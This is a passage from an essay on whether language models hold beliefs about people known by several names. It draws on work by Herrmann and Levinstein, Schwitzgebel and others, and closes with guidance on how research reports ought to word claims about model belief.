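*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief. The paper applies them to a model's internal representations because the model's behaviour provides limited evidence. For instance, researchers can't pay a model to bet on what it believes. The better a representation meets the requirements, the more belief-like it is. The last column of the table extends each requirement to names, which the paper does not discuss.

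| Requirement | What it demands | A version for two names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on subjects the model should know about | It marks well-documented facts as true under the canonical name |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent and doesn't change when a sentence is rephrased | It gives a statement the same truth value under both names |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects | A probe trained on canonical names also works for aliases |
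| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Altering it changes the answers under both names |

Correctness flips are compatible with coherence if the model doesn't know that the two names refer to the same person. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which describe the same situation and should therefore get the same degree of belief. Anyone who understands English can see that these sentences are equivalent. "Vesna Quill comes from Bergen" and "Greta Almonsen comes from Bergen" also describe the same situation, but recognizing this requires knowing that both names refer to the same singer.

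A probe's failure on aliases wouldn't prove that the model is incoherent either. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that could tell true statements from false ones with more than 80% accuracy. When they added statements containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original statements. A probe trained only on canonical names could fail on aliases for a similar reason.

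An early study of belief in models, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), measured how often models with about 100 million parameters gave the same answer to two versions of a question. The rate was 69.5% on a dataset that changed only the wording, and 25.8% on one that also used different names for the person asked about. When the first answer was correct, the rates were 91.8% and 37.2%.

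The name may not explain this whole difference. The dataset with aliases changed other wording along with the name, for example from "Mary Good" and "award received" to "Mary Lowe Good" and "winner of". Many of its questions also had several right answers, and a model that named a different award each time counted as inconsistent. The researchers concluded that their models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

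These standards don't settle how to interpret a flip, and there are at least four ways to do it.

### One belief that some names fail to bring up

A model may believe that David Guetta is a DJ even if it doesn't recall this when given the name "Jack Back". This fits the WikiProfile results, in which reasoning helped strong models recall many stored facts that they had failed to recall without it. On this account, the belief is about the man himself, and the failure is in retrieving it.

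If a model never gives the right answer for "Jack Back", a researcher can always insist that the model has the belief but can't access it. That claim could explain away any failure, so it needs evidence that the alias itself leads the model to the fact under some conditions. A prompt that mentions Guetta doesn't provide this evidence.

A stored fact may also fall short of a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that not every internal representation is a belief, even in minds that have beliefs, and that a belief is correct only if it is true. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses the idea that models are more like databases, which do not themselves aim to store only truthful or consistent information. A database might return Guetta's occupation for one search term and not another, but nobody would say it had a belief it couldn't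 access. Hase and colleagues think this comparison is weaker for models that developers have trained to be truthful. Pythia-12B, the source of many of the detailed results on names, has had no such training.

### A separate belief for each name

A model could instead have one de dicto belief about "David Guetta" and another about "Jack Back". *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a version of the mental-file theory in which each name has its own file. The model could then believe that Guetta is a DJ and that Back is an actor, without any contradiction it could notice. This explains the flip without assuming a hidden belief, and treats the model much as we would treat Kripke's Pierre.

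A wrong answer may be a guess rather than a belief. Pythia-12B's answer that Jack Back is an actor looks like a default guess, so the model may have no belief about him at all. To show that it has a second belief, researchers would need to find that it calls Back an actor in differently worded questions and gives answers that follow from this, such as that he has appeared in films. They would also need to find that it doesn't do the same for invented names.

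Another problem is how many beliefs to count. In an example from Nishida and colleagues, Pythia-12B answered that the novelist J. M. Coetzee was born in Cape Town, whether or not his name was written with full stops. It would be odd to conclude that the model had two beliefs that happened to agree. If similar spellings share a belief, the theory needs a way to decide when two names are different enough to count as separate beliefs.

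### Belief in degrees

Belief can come in degrees in two senses. One is confidence, as when someone is 70% sure that Quill comes from Bergen. The other is how closely a person's state resembles full belief, an idea that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has developed.

In *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), Schwitzgebel describes believing something as matching, to an appropriate degree, a "dispositional stereotype", which is a pattern of tendencies to act, feel and think as a believer would. Someone who believes that their neighbour is a singer will tend to describe her as one and be surprised to hear that she can't hold a tune. When someone fits only part of the pattern, he recommends in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that we describe their tendencies in more detail rather than simply attribute the belief to them or deny it.

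A researcher can describe a correctness flip by reporting that a model gives Guetta's occupation under his usual name, fails to give it under "Jack Back" and gives it again after a reminder. There may be no further fact about whether the model really has a belief about his occupation.

Schwitzgebel's stereotype for belief includes conscious experience, which a model may not have. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls accounts that leave out experience "narrow dispositionalism" and those that include it "wide dispositionalism". Asking about an entity under different names can test only for belief in the narrow sense.

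Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied Schwitzgebel's approach to models' choices. They had models choose between pairs of options with four attributes each, such as drugs that differed in safety and efficacy, and estimated from the choices how much weight each model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80% of the choices in new cases. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the one inferred from their choices only 61% of the time. The models therefore fitted the pattern better in their choices than in their reports about those choices, so a model's own account of what guides its answers is only partial evidence.

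Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's account. On rival "deep" accounts, a belief is a feature of the mind that causes the pattern of behaviour. This matters for names because a model that stores facts separately under each of an entity's names and one that stores them once for all the names might give identical answers today, and describing those answers would not reveal how each model stores the facts.

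Schwitzgebel could reply that potential behaviour counts too, as he states in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. The two models might respond differently if developers trained them on a new fact about Guetta. But it isn't obvious that a model's behaviour after further training shows what it believes now.

### Strings that lead to other strings

A sceptic can deny that the model has any belief about the entity. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a language model in the strict sense as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" are different sequences, so it isn't surprising that they lead to different outputs. Shanahan also ties belief to behaviour, and notes that such a model doesn't do anything until it is part of a larger system, such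 as a chatbot. But he thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as the systems built around a model become more sophisticated.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues discuss another sceptical view, that a model simulates the many people who wrote its training text. Any beliefs would then belong to the simulated writers. A question about "Greta Almonsen" might make the model write like a local historian, while one about "Vesna Quill" might make it write like a music journalist, and the two writers would know different things about the same woman.

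Herrmann and Levinstein answer the more general argument that models can't have beliefs because they only predict text. They point out that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced successfully, but humans also came to track the truth, at least in some areas. Similarly, a model might track the truth because this helps it predict text. A purely sceptical account also has to explain why editing a fact under one name sometimes changes the answer under another. Similarity between the strings isn't enough to explain this if the names share no words.

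### Results that would favour each interpretation

| Interpretation | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| One belief that some names fail to bring up | Strengthening the alias's own representation restores the answer, and changing the fact under one name changes it under the other | The alias never leads to the fact, even though the model reliably links the two names |
| A separate belief for each name | The model gives steady but different answers under the two names and draws consequences from both | The answer under the alias is only a default, or changes carry over between names with no words in common |
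| Belief in degrees | Success varies gradually across names, tasks and wordings | Almost every name either always works or never does |
| Strings that lead to other strings | No underlying belief predicts the answers when the task or wording changes | One inferred belief predicts answers to new kinds of questions under very different names |

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a method that could help to distinguish these. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. For each case they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then inferred a single number, z, as the model's degree of belief about the case. For yes-or-no answers, they assumed that

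log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are constants estimated for each prompt. Beliefs inferred from some of a model's answers then served to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable improvement.

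Smolin and Wilder varied the task but not the names, so their results don't show that a belief carries over from one name to another. Researchers could adapt the method by asking half of the questions under the canonical name and half under an alias:

- If one number per fact predicts the answers under both names, this favours a single belief.
- If the predictions become much better with a separate number for each name, this favours separate beliefs.
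- If one number is enough but β is lower for the alias, the same belief may guide answers less reliably from that name. For example, with z = 0.9 and α = 0, the model would answer "yes" 99% of the time if β were 2 but only 75% of the time if β were 0.5.
- If no such numbers predict the answers well, this favours the sceptic.

The questions would again have to exclude clues and default answers. Even a good result wouldn't convince everyone. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

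### Why people would fail the same test

Premise 1 is a stricter standard than we apply to people. Someone who has never heard the name "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" can still believe that Stevie Wonder is a singer. RedirectQA contains thousands of aliases, many of them obscure, and few people could answer questions consistently across all of them.

*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind* (2024) gives another example, in which a child named Abby hears about coyotes and thinks they are mean monsters. The next day she sees some at a zoo and thinks they are a sweet kind of dog, without realising that they are the animals she heard about. It is hard to say whether she believes that coyotes are mean, but it would be strange to say she has no beliefs about them.

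Hase, Kozareva and colleagues warn that strict definitions of belief exclude many beliefs that real people hold. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent, and Smolin and Wilder note that people, too, contradict themselves when they state probabilities or make decisions. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about reference, warning against holding models to a higher standard than children.

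Some consistency is still a reasonable requirement. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, looks for beliefs that stay consistent across related questions. Without this check, a lucky guess could be mistaken for a belief. A fair test of names would use aliases that the model can link to the entity and would allow for occasional failures of recall. It could also give people the same questions, after checking which aliases they know.

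But a model's failure isn't excused just because a person would fail too. Abby fails because nobody has told her that the animals at the zoo are coyotes. A model may have been trained on hundreds of sentences that link two names and still fail to recall a fact about the entity when given one of them. Ignorance of the identity is then a less convincing excuse, though the failure still doesn't show that the model lacks the belief.

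### What a report may claim

A careful report states what the researchers tested before it mentions belief. The table uses Guetta's occupation as an example and assumes that the researchers asked each question several times and checked for clues and default answers. An intervention here means changing something inside the model under one name and checking the answer under another, with an unrelated person as a control.

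| Test and result | What the report may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| One name, right answer | The model recalls the occupation when asked about "David Guetta" | The model knows it under any name |
| One name, wrong answer | The model didn't recall the occupation under this name | The model lacks the fact or the belief |
| Several names, all right | The model answers as if it had one belief about him, at least under these names | The model stores the fact only once |
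| Several names, mixed answers | Recall worked under some names and failed under others, which the report should list | The model has no belief, or has two contradictory ones |
| Several names, and the intervention carries over | These names share something inside the model that affects this answer | The same is true of other names and facts, or the model has beliefs in the full human sense |
| Several names, and the intervention doesn't carry over | This intervention found no link between the names | The model has a separate belief for each name |

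A report can word its claims using the distinction between de dicto belief, which is tied to a particular way of naming the entity, and de re belief, which is about the entity itself. If only one name was tested, the report should put that name in quotation marks, because the result may depend on it. If the model also succeeds under several names that share no words, it is more reasonable to write that the model recalls something about the entity itself.

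The report should also specify which system the researchers tested and whether it could reason before answering. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their probabilities depended on the reasoning text that preceded the answer. A belief may therefore belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model in general. If a model gets Jack Back's occupation right only after a reminder that he is David Guetta, the report should mention the reminder.

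A report that uses the word "belief" should define it. "The model has a belief about Guetta" could mean that the model's answers fit a pattern, that it has stored a fact, or that an internal representation meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Testing several names can support the first claim without supporting the other two.
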